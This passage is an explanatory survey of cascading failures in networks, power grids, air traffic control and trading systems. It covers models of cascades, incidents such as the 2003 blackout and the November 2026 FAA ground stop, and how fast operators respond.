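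Slammer contained no instructions to destroy anything, but according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), its traffic alone disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled only every 37 minutes but infected more than 359,000 machines. A faster growth rate means a fault reaches vulnerable machines sooner, but the total it can affect depends on how many machines share the weakness.

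### Watts: failures that need several failed neighbours

The branching model leaves out which machines are connected. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each node has randomly chosen neighbours and fails when a certain fraction of them have failed. With a threshold of 18%, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours fails only after two of them have failed.

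A single initial failure can therefore spread at first only through nodes with few neighbours. Watts derives the condition for a system-wide cascade by following a link to a random neighbour. If that neighbour has k links and fails, it can pass the failure along the other k − 1. Nodes with many links are also more likely to be at the end of any given link. Averaging over all nodes gives:

R = Σ k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) / z

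Here p(k) is the share of nodes with k neighbours, v(k) is the share of those that fail when exactly one neighbour has failed, and z is the average number of neighbours. System-wide cascades are possible when R is above 1. *Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* likewise treats the model as a branching process. With a threshold of 18% and randomly placed links, the formula gives these values:

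| Average number of neighbours | R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 |

Adding links to a network that has very few makes it more fragile at first, because failures gain paths to other nodes. Further links eventually make it less fragile, because most nodes then have enough working neighbours to keep running when one fails.

Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare, but they reach almost the whole network. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials near this limit, 999 initial failures stayed small and one, indistinguishable from the others beforehand, brought down the whole network.

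Watts meant his model to describe people's decisions, such as whether to see a film that friends have seen, as much as machines. The threshold rule suits a pool of identical servers, which can lose some members and carry on. It suits hard dependencies poorly, because a service fails if any one of them fails, so each additional one makes the service more vulnerable. In the lower half of the table, R falls as links are added. A designer who applied that result to hard dependencies would wrongly conclude that adding more of them reduces the spread of faults.

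### Motter and Lai: load that moves elsewhere

Motter and Lai (2002) model overload in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of such paths through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, so when α is 0.2 it can carry 20% more than it did initially. When a node fails, the shortest paths change, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too. The calculation repeats until no more nodes fail.

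In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes had very many links, removing a random node usually did little harm. But with 20% spare capacity (α = 0.2), removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node had twice the capacity it needed, such a removal shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. By contrast, a network in which every node had exactly three links had no cascades, even with 5% spare capacity.

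If servers share work equally and each has capacity 20% above its load, the pool can lose one server in six before the rest overload. In a model where displaced traffic concentrates on a few alternative paths, the same margin can be too small to absorb even a single loss. A network's average spare capacity is therefore not a reliable measure of its safety.

*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the model to a map of the British high-voltage grid and finds that losing one line can overload distant lines. Random failures are harmless in small numbers, but according to the review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), losing enough randomly chosen nodes can make the network collapse abruptly.

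### Buldyrev: two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node is paired with a node in the other, and neither works without its partner. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. When some power stations fail, the computers paired with them fail too. This cuts off other computers, which disables more power stations, and so on.

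A single random network needs an average of one working neighbour per node to keep a large connected part, while a pair of interdependent networks needs about 2.46. If nodes have four neighbours on average, a single network keeps a large connected part until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but an interdependent pair collapses after losing 39%.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) notes that a single network breaks up gradually, while an interdependent pair collapses abruptly. In the example, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the critical point, and essentially none just after it. If the initial damage is slightly beyond that point, the cascade continues for many rounds, each doing little further damage, before the final collapse. An operator who sees it slow down might therefore mistakenly conclude that it is ending.

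In a single network, hubs (nodes with many links) hold the rest together when random nodes fail. Buldyrev and colleagues also find that hubs lose this value in the interdependent pair, where a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

The model makes the strong assumptions that every node has exactly one partner with no substitute, that the pairing is random, and that failure is immediate. In practice, a battery that kept the computers running would break the loop for a few hours. Operators might also place a control computer close to the station it controls, so that both lose their connections together and the damage doesn't keep spreading to new places. The model is best taken as a warning that two networks can be unsafe together even if each passes a safety test on its own.

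### Does a map of the connections predict real blackouts?

A topological model describes a system mainly by its connections. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) object that electricity divides among all available routes according to physical laws, rather than taking the shortest path or moving from a failed node to the nearest ones, as such models often assume. A failed node's neighbour may therefore end up carrying less power than before.

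One study simulated the removal of up to ten nodes in 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America. For each case, it compared connectivity loss, which measures how many generators the average node can no longer reach, with the size of the blackout in a simulation that included approximate power flows. The correlation was 0.477, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was only 0.210. Many disturbances that barely affected connectivity caused very large blackouts.

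By all the measures, deliberate attacks on important nodes do more damage than random failures, but the measures differed on which nodes matter most. In the blackout simulation, removing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off 72% of demand on average, against 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. An earlier topological study, which attracted attention from the US government and the press, had concluded instead that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be especially harmful, and a utility that relied on it might have protected the wrong substations.

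Hines and colleagues didn't test any of the three network models described above, and their finding affects each model differently. Connectivity loss doesn't include a cascade. Motter and Lai's model does, and its heavily loaded nodes are also the dangerous ones in the blackout simulation, but its assumption about shortest paths is a weak point. Watts's and Buldyrev's models don't include power flow, so they can't be used to predict which line will fail next. Hines and colleagues also compared two kinds of simulation with each other, not with actual blackouts.

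The objection seems to apply to software as well, but programmers write the rules by which a load balancer or a failover system moves work, so an engineer can look them up and put them into a model. A diagram that shows only which services communicate leaves those rules out, and it would have made Microsoft's regional gateways look like safe substitutes for one another.

### What operators can measure

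An operator can estimate R from incident records by dividing the number of failures that other failures caused by the number of all failures. The operator has to calculate it separately for different levels of load, because R for the whole year can look very safe even when R is much higher on busy days. Suppose a company records 500 failures in a year, and 50 of them resulted from earlier ones. R for the year is 50/500, or 0.1. If 40 of the 500 happened on the busiest days, and 24 of those 40 resulted from earlier ones, R on those days was 0.6.

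It is hard to tell which failures caused which. If the operator judges by timing, a shared defect that stops twenty machines in one minute will look like a cascade. Power engineers have the same problem with transmission lines, and *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) addresses it with data that utilities already collect. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the branching model to several types of outage that can cause one another. Outage records can also replace the map of physical connections. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) finds that outages spread between neighbours in a network of influences, which differs from the physical layout of the grid.

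During an incident, operators can watch for activity that should never occur. The best early data on Slammer came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which recorded everything sent to it. No ordinary traffic should have gone there, so researchers could use this small sample to estimate the worm's activity across the internet. After the ARPANET collapse, Rosen wanted each node to detect when a high-priority process was using too much of its resources and to put itself into a state from which engineers could restart it remotely. Detection would need to be very reliable, because a false alarm would take a working node out of service.

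Large cascades are too rare to measure directly. If one fault in 1,000 sets off a system-wide cascade, as in Watts's trials near the upper limit, an operator has a 90% chance of seeing no such cascade in 100 faults and a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000. Near misses are more useful because they are more common. After each ordinary failure, the operator can record how close the most heavily loaded surviving machine came to its limit, and track whether that margin is shrinking from month to month.

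## Power grids and air traffic control: when software faults reach physical services

A software fault can stop physical equipment that is working properly. In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated an office computer that collected data from the plant's control system. Krebs reported in the Washington Post that when the office computer restarted, it reset the matching data in the control system. The safety system treated the missing readings as a drop in cooling water, although the water level had not changed, and shut down the reactor, which stayed off for 48 hours.

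At Hatch, software gave a wrong command. Software faults can also mislead operators about the state of their equipment, or cut off a service the equipment needs, such as the connection between a radar and a controller's screen. In November 2026, the loss of such connections stopped departures across the United States.

### The ground stop of November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses 22 en route centres to direct aircraft flying between airports. Controllers talk to pilots through distant antennas, and a network carries the radio signals in both directions (KSL, *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*). A contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates the network, which also carries radar data.

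On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, an L3Harris technician was installing a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper lines to fibre. The FAA's network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable, according to MeriTalk. A modern network could easily handle that rate, but much of the FAA's network still uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), an old technology that runs mostly over copper wire.

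Controllers at Indianapolis Center were the first to have trouble reaching flight crews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. The instability affected 17 of the 22 en route centres and several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. The FAA then ordered a ground stop, which keeps departing aircraft on the ground. WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* puts the order at 3:54 PM Eastern time, 18 minutes after the first reported instability, while CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* puts it at 3:36. The stop ended at 8:15 PM, so it lasted between 4 hours 21 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes.

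A ground stop reduces demand on air traffic control by keeping more aircraft from taking off, much as load shedding reduces demand on a power grid. The FAA couldn't pause the flights of the about 3,500 aircraft already in the air, but controllers landed them safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. The aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment also kept working because it communicates directly with other aircraft, without the ground network.

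The number of cancellations the fault caused is uncertain. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and warned that the ground stop didn't directly cause them all. FlightAware, a company that tracks flights, counted 9,132, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Reports of more than 18,000 cancellations cover three days, during which airlines were still moving crews and aircraft back into position. The later cancellations were partly a second cascade that spread through airline schedules after the network had recovered.

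### Four explanations for one flood

On the first evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old switches, old routers and copper lines. The Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026) reports that he said none of the newly upgraded technology was involved. Within two days, the FAA had identified two possible sources of the traffic, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that L3Harris had replaced the Amarillo router three weeks earlier. The first explanation suited Duffy, who was asking Congress for billions of dollars to replace the old network. It was also an easy mistake to make, because the equipment that had visibly become unstable was old.

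L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking both sites. As a precaution, the FAA then disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee a fuller account on 1 December, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician had tried to install the device on 21 October and given up. When he returned on 13 November, he didn't know that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", and the resulting flood of signals reached the rest of the network over a backup copper line.

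Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, causing a "loop of data". In such a loop, machines keep passing a message around a circle of connections because nothing removes it. If they also send each message to all their neighbours, the number of copies can grow with every pass. The ARPANET's three reports circulated in a similar loop in 1980.

L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. It says it has asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, denies that it is a router. HPE's chief executive calls it a simple bridge between old TDM circuits and modern networks, according to Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*. He says it worked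 as configured, but with multicasting (sending one message to many recipients), which this job didn't require.

HPE also says it isn't the manufacturer that L3Harris asked for new software. The old routers came from Cisco. When Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*) asked whether Cisco was supplying the update, Cisco didn't answer and L3Harris wouldn't say.

These accounts could all be partly right. A damaged fibre line could have prevented normal configuration, an unneeded feature could have sent messages too widely, and older routers could have handled those messages badly. Each company mostly emphasises another party's part in the failure. The accounts do imply different repairs. If the configuration was the problem, switching off the feature is enough, but if two products can't work together safely, the FAA needs new software before it connects more of them. Amarillo's role remains unclear,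 since a bad installation in Arkansas doesn't explain why a second site flooded the network.

Bedford called the weakness a "design flaw" that stayed hidden until three elements coincided. This resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, which arise from unforeseeable interactions, except that the failed attempt in October was a warning, and it was foreseeable that a technician might still force through an installation. Duffy also said that L3Harris monitored the network inadequately.

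On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's supervision of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He accused the company of withholding its network logs. L3Harris says FAA officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that the FAA hasn't been able to interview the technician.

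### Why 68 quiet installations proved little

The government says that 68 similar devices had gone into service without trouble. This looks like a successful staged rollout, but 68 is a small number for a project expected to convert more than 3,600 routers. Suppose each installation had an independent 1% chance of starting a flood. The chance of 68 quiet installations in a row would be:

0.99^68 ≈ 0.50, or 50%

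At the same 1% rate, 3,600 installations would produce about 36 floods. The first 68 installations were therefore too few to distinguish a safe device from one that would repeatedly disrupt air traffic, especially if a flood could start only when a fibre line was damaged.

The FAA also misjudged how far a fault at El Dorado could reach. Asked why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy said his department had expected work at the remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. The FAA usually schedules work at night for major facilities and during the day for remote sites, which makes sense if a site's importance depends on how many aircraft it serves. But a site that can send messages to the whole network needs the same caution as a major centre.

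A backup line can fail when it is needed, or it can work and spread the fault. An airline executive attributed a 2025 outage at Dallas's two main airports to two cut fibre cables, which affected both the primary and the secondary data paths. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the redundancy worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. In Arkansas, the backup line worked, and by Bedford's account the flood spread over it.

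Contractors also set off the nationwide ground stop of January 2023, which lasted about 90 minutes. *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* (Schaper, 2023) reports that they accidentally deleted files while working on the database of safety notices that pilots read before a flight. The FAA had adopted procedures for testing design changes after an earlier router failure in 2009, but Bedford now says he doesn't think they have been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

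### The blackout of August 2003

An electricity grid can't pause while engineers look for a fault, because power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. Operators can disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest, but only if they notice the danger in time. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio didn't notice it in time, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

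The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces the blackout of August 14, 2003 to the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Software in the utility's control room was supposed to warn operators when a line failed or a voltage left its normal range. That afternoon the software stalled without any sign, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

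| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines touch trees and shut off |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line shuts off |
| 16:10:36 to 16:13 | Most of the collapse takes place |

The backup server didn't help because failover gave it the same stalled program. Technicians restarted the servers and saw that they were running again, but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms had come back. General Electric, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, a defect that appears only when two processes use the same data at nearly the same moment. A race condition also emptied DynamoDB's address record in 2025.

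The three lines shut off because they sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, not because of a software fault. A power line heats up and sags as it carries more current, but none of these lines was overloaded. They were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated limits when they touched the trees. After each one shut off, its power moved to other lines, much as traffic in an overloaded server pool moves to the remaining servers when one fails.

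Other utilities phoned FirstEnergy to ask about the disturbances, but its operators saw no sign of them on their screens. The operators first showed signs of realising that their computers were giving them wrong information at about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms stopped. The regional coordinator, MISO, might have caught the problem, but its program for estimating the state of the grid was also not working for much of the afternoon. An analyst had corrected one fault in the program and forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on. It was fully working again at about 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis–Star line shut off.

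After that line was lost, the failures spread too fast for people to stop them, and more than 500 generating units shut down. The task force estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand might have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had the authority to do this, but the software fault had disabled their alarms during the slow part of the cascade, so they had no reason to consider it while they could still have acted.

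### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a cascade of rising voltage. The blackout involved no comparable software failure.

Excessive voltage can burn out equipment, so generators disconnect themselves above a set limit. Many generators also help hold the voltage down while connected. When they disconnect, the voltage rises further and may push other generators past their limits. Each protective device works correctly, but together they form the kind of loop that Farahbakhsh and colleagues call a metastable fault.

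Spain's grid went through two periods of unusual oscillation in the half hour before the blackout. The measures operators took to calm them also tended to raise the voltage. At 12:32:57 local time, a large transformer that connected generators near Granada shut off. Solar and wind plants in several provinces followed, and by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer shut off, the Spanish and Portuguese systems had collapsed.

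Working alarms would have given operators in Ohio more than an hour to respond, but even perfect alarms would have changed little during those 27 seconds in Spain, because nobody could have read them, chosen a remedy and carried it out in time. The opportunities to prevent the Spanish blackout came earlier, in the voltage-control requirements for generators and in how operators prepared the grid that morning.

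### When data centres leave the grid

In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, a grid suffers when it loses the computers that control it. It can also suffer when computers suddenly stop drawing power from it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes such a case in an incident review published in January 2025. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line. This caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly that much power.

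The data centres had disconnected themselves from the grid. A data centre switches to batteries and generators when the voltage falls, and it normally returns to the grid once the voltage recovers. But some of the equipment counted the voltage drops, and after three within a minute it kept the data centre on backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. This is reasonable protection for a single building, since a supply that fails three times in a minute will probably fail again. However, many nearby data centres had similar settings, and the same six drops reached them all. For the grid, their disconnection was a common-cause failure, although the computers inside kept running.

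With so much demand gone, the grid had too much power. Its frequency rose from 60 to about 60.05 hertz, and its voltage rose until operators switched off equipment that had been supporting it. Neither change was dangerous that evening. NERC is concerned that a much larger group of data centres could disconnect in the same way, since planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a power station and paid less attention to the sudden loss of customers. In September 2025, it issued an alert recommending that grid companies study how large computing loads behave during disturbances. Operators also have to control how data centres reconnect, since 1,500 megawatts returning at once would cause another disturbance.

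### Where operators use AI

The relays and protective devices in these blackouts act on live equipment within fractions of a second, but they follow fixed rules and aren't AI. In most publicly documented uses of AI in grid and power plant control rooms, the AI provides information and human operators take any action.

Britain's national grid operator has used machine-learning forecasts of solar power, developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix, to help decide how much backup generation to keep ready. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of software that summarises equipment outage reports for staff. The utility PG&E introduced a generative AI tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in 2024 to search technical documents. The AI cannot open a circuit breaker or change a reactor's power in any of these uses.

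AI programs directly control equipment in some narrower settings. Google reported in 2018 that an AI system that had previously recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff was now applying them itself. A conventional control system checked the AI's instructions against safety limits, and the staff could take over. In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa let an AI program spend 35 days running a chemical plant's distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The plant adopted the program for regular use the following year. Both programs adjust a few controls to meet a measurable goal, a much narrower job than deciding how to restore a failing grid.

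Official guidance on AI in industrial control also favours keeping people responsible for safety decisions. But an AI system that only advises operators can still cause physical harm. If a program that summarises alarms left out a failed power line, operators relying on it would be in much the same position as FirstEnergy's, and they might be slower to doubt a fluent summary than a blank screen.

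## How fast cascades run and how long people take to respond

Operators fast enough to limit the Ohio blackout of 2003 would still have been far too slow for the Spanish one of 2025. A response has four steps. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosis means finding out what it is, decision means choosing a remedy, and action means carrying it out. People can contain a fault only if:

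detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to the point of no easy return

The point of no easy return is the moment after which removing the original fault no longer restores the service. In the worked example of a retry storm, this deadline for operators falls between the fourth and fifth steps of the surge. In the AWS outage of October 2025, it passed sometime while the leases on physical servers were expiring.

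In some systems, a late repair is no harder than an early one. The shop's payment servers run out of database connections 200 seconds after the sale begins. An alarm that sounds when half the connections are gone leaves an engineer 100 seconds, which is barely enough time to find a laptop and log in. If the engineer is too late, the shop loses sales, but a restart an hour later frees the connections just as well. While the sale lasts, though, they run out again 200 seconds after a restart.

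### What a delay costs

If the number of affected machines doubles every d minutes, a delay of t minutes multiplies that number by 2^(t/d). For example, if the number doubles every 10 minutes and engineers need 50 minutes to diagnose the fault, it grows by a factor of 2^5, or 32, during the diagnosis. If detection takes another 5 minutes, choosing a response 10 and carrying it out 15, the total delay is 80 minutes and the factor is 256.

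In this example, saving ten minutes at any step halves the damage. Diagnosis is hard to speed up because nobody knows beforehand what the fault will be. Decisions are easier to speed up, since managers can settle in advance who may switch a service off and when.

How much it helps to respond ten minutes sooner depends on how fast the fault spreads. If the number of affected machines doubles every hour, responding ten minutes sooner reduces the damage by only about 11%. The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected nearly every vulnerable machine in the first ten minutes, so a response after 50 minutes was no better than one after an hour. A quicker human response helps most when the doubling time is between these two.

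### Six incidents compared

The table gives the time from the onset of each incident to its later stages. "Wide effect" means harm to a large part of the system. "Containment" means that engineers had removed the original fault or ended the main disruption.

| Incident | Onset | Wide effect | Diagnosis | Containment | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 11:48 PM Pacific | at once | 50 min | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
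| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 11:28 UTC | within minutes | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | about 10:45 AM Pacific | within seconds | within 10 min | 40 min | 2 h 40 min in the largest region, longer for some products |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | 16:20 UTC | under 2 h | 8 h 10 min | 23 h 50 min | 35 h 55 min |
| FAA, November 2026 | about 3:30 PM Eastern | | several hours | | 4 h 45 min until departures resumed |
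| Iberia, April 2025 | 12:32:57 PM local | 27 seconds | | | about 15½ h in Spain |

The figures for AWS and Cloudflare come mostly from the companies' own reports, and ThousandEyes (2025) measured how quickly Cloudflare's errors spread. The text of Cloudflare's report puts the onset at 11:20, eight minutes earlier than its timeline. BTW Media gives the later times for Google, and Cyber Security News matches its figures for diagnosis and containment. Most of Microsoft's times are in El Cronista and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the start and end of the air traffic failure.

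Published accounts don't give the time when L3Harris blocked the two sites that were flooding the FAA's network. The Iberian blackout has no containment time because the whole peninsula lost power before anyone could act. Investigators took months to establish its causes, but the grid companies could restore power without knowing them.

### Which step takes longest

In Cloudflare's outage, detection took three minutes, diagnosis took two hours and six minutes, and everything after that took 53 minutes. Google's engineers needed at most ten minutes to detect and diagnose their fault, then 15 to prepare an emergency switch and another 15 to send it to every region. Both faults were bad data that crashed a program, so the type of fault can't explain why one diagnosis took at least twelve times as long as the other.

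The symptoms misled Cloudflare's engineers. They started with Workers KV, a storage service, because its slow responses were the first sign of trouble, and they also suspected an attack. Meanwhile, Cloudflare's diagnostic programs, which automatically collect extra information about unexpected errors, had so many errors to process that they used up processing power and slowed the websites that still loaded.

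Detection can also be slow, even when hundreds of engineers are already working on an outage, probably because a new fault doesn't stand out much among the effects of earlier ones. AWS reports that its load balancers began to produce connection errors at 5:30 AM, but its monitoring didn't detect the problem until 6:52. Engineers took another 2 hours 44 minutes to switch off the automatic failover that was removing healthy machines, and by then the outage was nearly ten hours old.

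L3Harris's operations centre in Florida, which tracks outages in the air traffic network in real time, couldn't immediately identify the address that the flood was coming from, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage*. One of CBS's sources said the address should have been obvious at once. L3Harris says it monitors the network around the clock.

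Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that an FAA employee helped find the site in Arkansas hours after the trouble began. It also cites a Cisco review that blames L3Harris's slow detection for prolonging the failure. Cisco made the routers that were overwhelmed, so it has a reason to emphasise others' mistakes, but the anonymous sources and the transportation secretary make a similar complaint.

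Customers often have to diagnose a failure on their own. Google knew the cause within ten minutes but published its first notice after about an hour, partly because its system for public notices depended on the cloud that had failed. The *Incident Review* log from GitLab, a software company that uses Google Cloud, records that the status page acknowledged the outage at 18:49. The news that Google had identified the root cause appears at 20:00. If the log uses UTC, which fits the one-hour figure, GitLab got that news more than two hours after Google's engineers found the cause.

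### Acting before the diagnosis

The FAA limited the danger to aircraft by ordering its ground stop within half an hour of the first trouble, hours before anyone found the source.

Cloudflare's engineers also reduced the harm before they understood its cause. At 13:05 they made Workers KV and a login service bypass the newest version of the failing program, and errors fell. They weren't confident of the cause until 32 minutes later.

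Diagnosis is often the longest step in responding to a failure. Operators can save that time by acting without a diagnosis, but only if the remedy is safe for a wide range of causes. Keeping aircraft on the ground, for example, is safe whether the fault lies in a router, a cable or a database. Changes to the failing system are less dependable. Microsoft admitted that some of its earlier recovery changes had not worked as expected, according to Financial Express (2026).

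### Knight Capital, August 2012

At the brokerage Knight Capital, an attempted repair made a failure worse while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute on average. On 1 August 2012 Knight, which handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. It eventually lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years before the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

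One of Knight's programs took customers' orders, divided each into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had an old function, Power Peg, that counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders without limit.

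In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code over several days but missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

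At 8:01 AM on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still used the flag's old meaning and started Power Peg. That server and the others that later also ran it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

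Senior staff noticed almost immediately that large positions were building up in one account, but they couldn't easily find out why because the account mixed trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. The staff's monitoring program didn't display account limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

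Then the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too, while orders with the flag kept arriving. Reverting to an earlier version is usually one of the safest repairs, and it would have been reasonable if the new code had been at fault. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

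Knight detected the problem quickly but still failed the response-time condition. It could have stopped the loss without finding the cause, by disconnecting the program from the market. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such incidents and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, staff kept looking for the cause while the program continued to trade. Stopping a broker's main trading program is expensive if the alarm is false, which may explain why nobody did it at once.

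The losses also show how much harm a fault can do without spreading to many machines. This fault began on one server and reached the others only through the repair. Its effects were wider in the market, where the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

### Market events shorter than a second

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, but some market disturbances end before a person could notice them. Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for these in US share prices recorded to the millisecond between 2006 and early 2011 (*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, 2013). They defined a crash as at least ten consecutive falls in a share's price, totalling more than 0.8%, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same movement upwards.

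Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. For comparison, they cite the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to realise that the king is in danger. The sizes of the longer events roughly followed a power law, a pattern in which large events become rarer at a steady rate, but the sizes of events shorter than about a second did not. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, in which many trading programs with similar strategies act at the same moment.

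Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offer a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They examined such crashes in the four most volatile months of a similar period and blamed the structure of the market, especially intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader trade against the available orders on several exchanges at once. One large sell order of this kind can fill every buy order at ten successive prices within milliseconds. A single trader can therefore leave the same price record as many programs reacting to one another.

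This objection is serious, because you can't tell from prices alone who placed the orders. Johnson and colleagues also suggest a link between these events and the 2008 financial crisis, since bank shares had the most of them. But bank shares were unusually volatile in those years, so they would have passed a 0.8% threshold more often anyway. The study is convincing evidence that prices can jump faster than anyone can react, but much weaker evidence of a cascade among machines. A brief jump in one share is also a much smaller event than a failure of the market. The Flash Crash of May 2010, which affected thousands of shares, took minutes.

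### Too many alarms

People can respond too slowly even when they have hours. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier. A valve was shut but the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel that it couldn't leave. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, published its investigation report in 1997.

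In the last 10.7 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. Reading every alarm would have taken all their attention, and few of the alarms helped explain what was wrong. HSE criticised the number of alarms, how the plant ranked them, and displays that gave no overview of the process. An operator in this position is not much better off than FirstEnergy's staff in 2003, who received no alarms.

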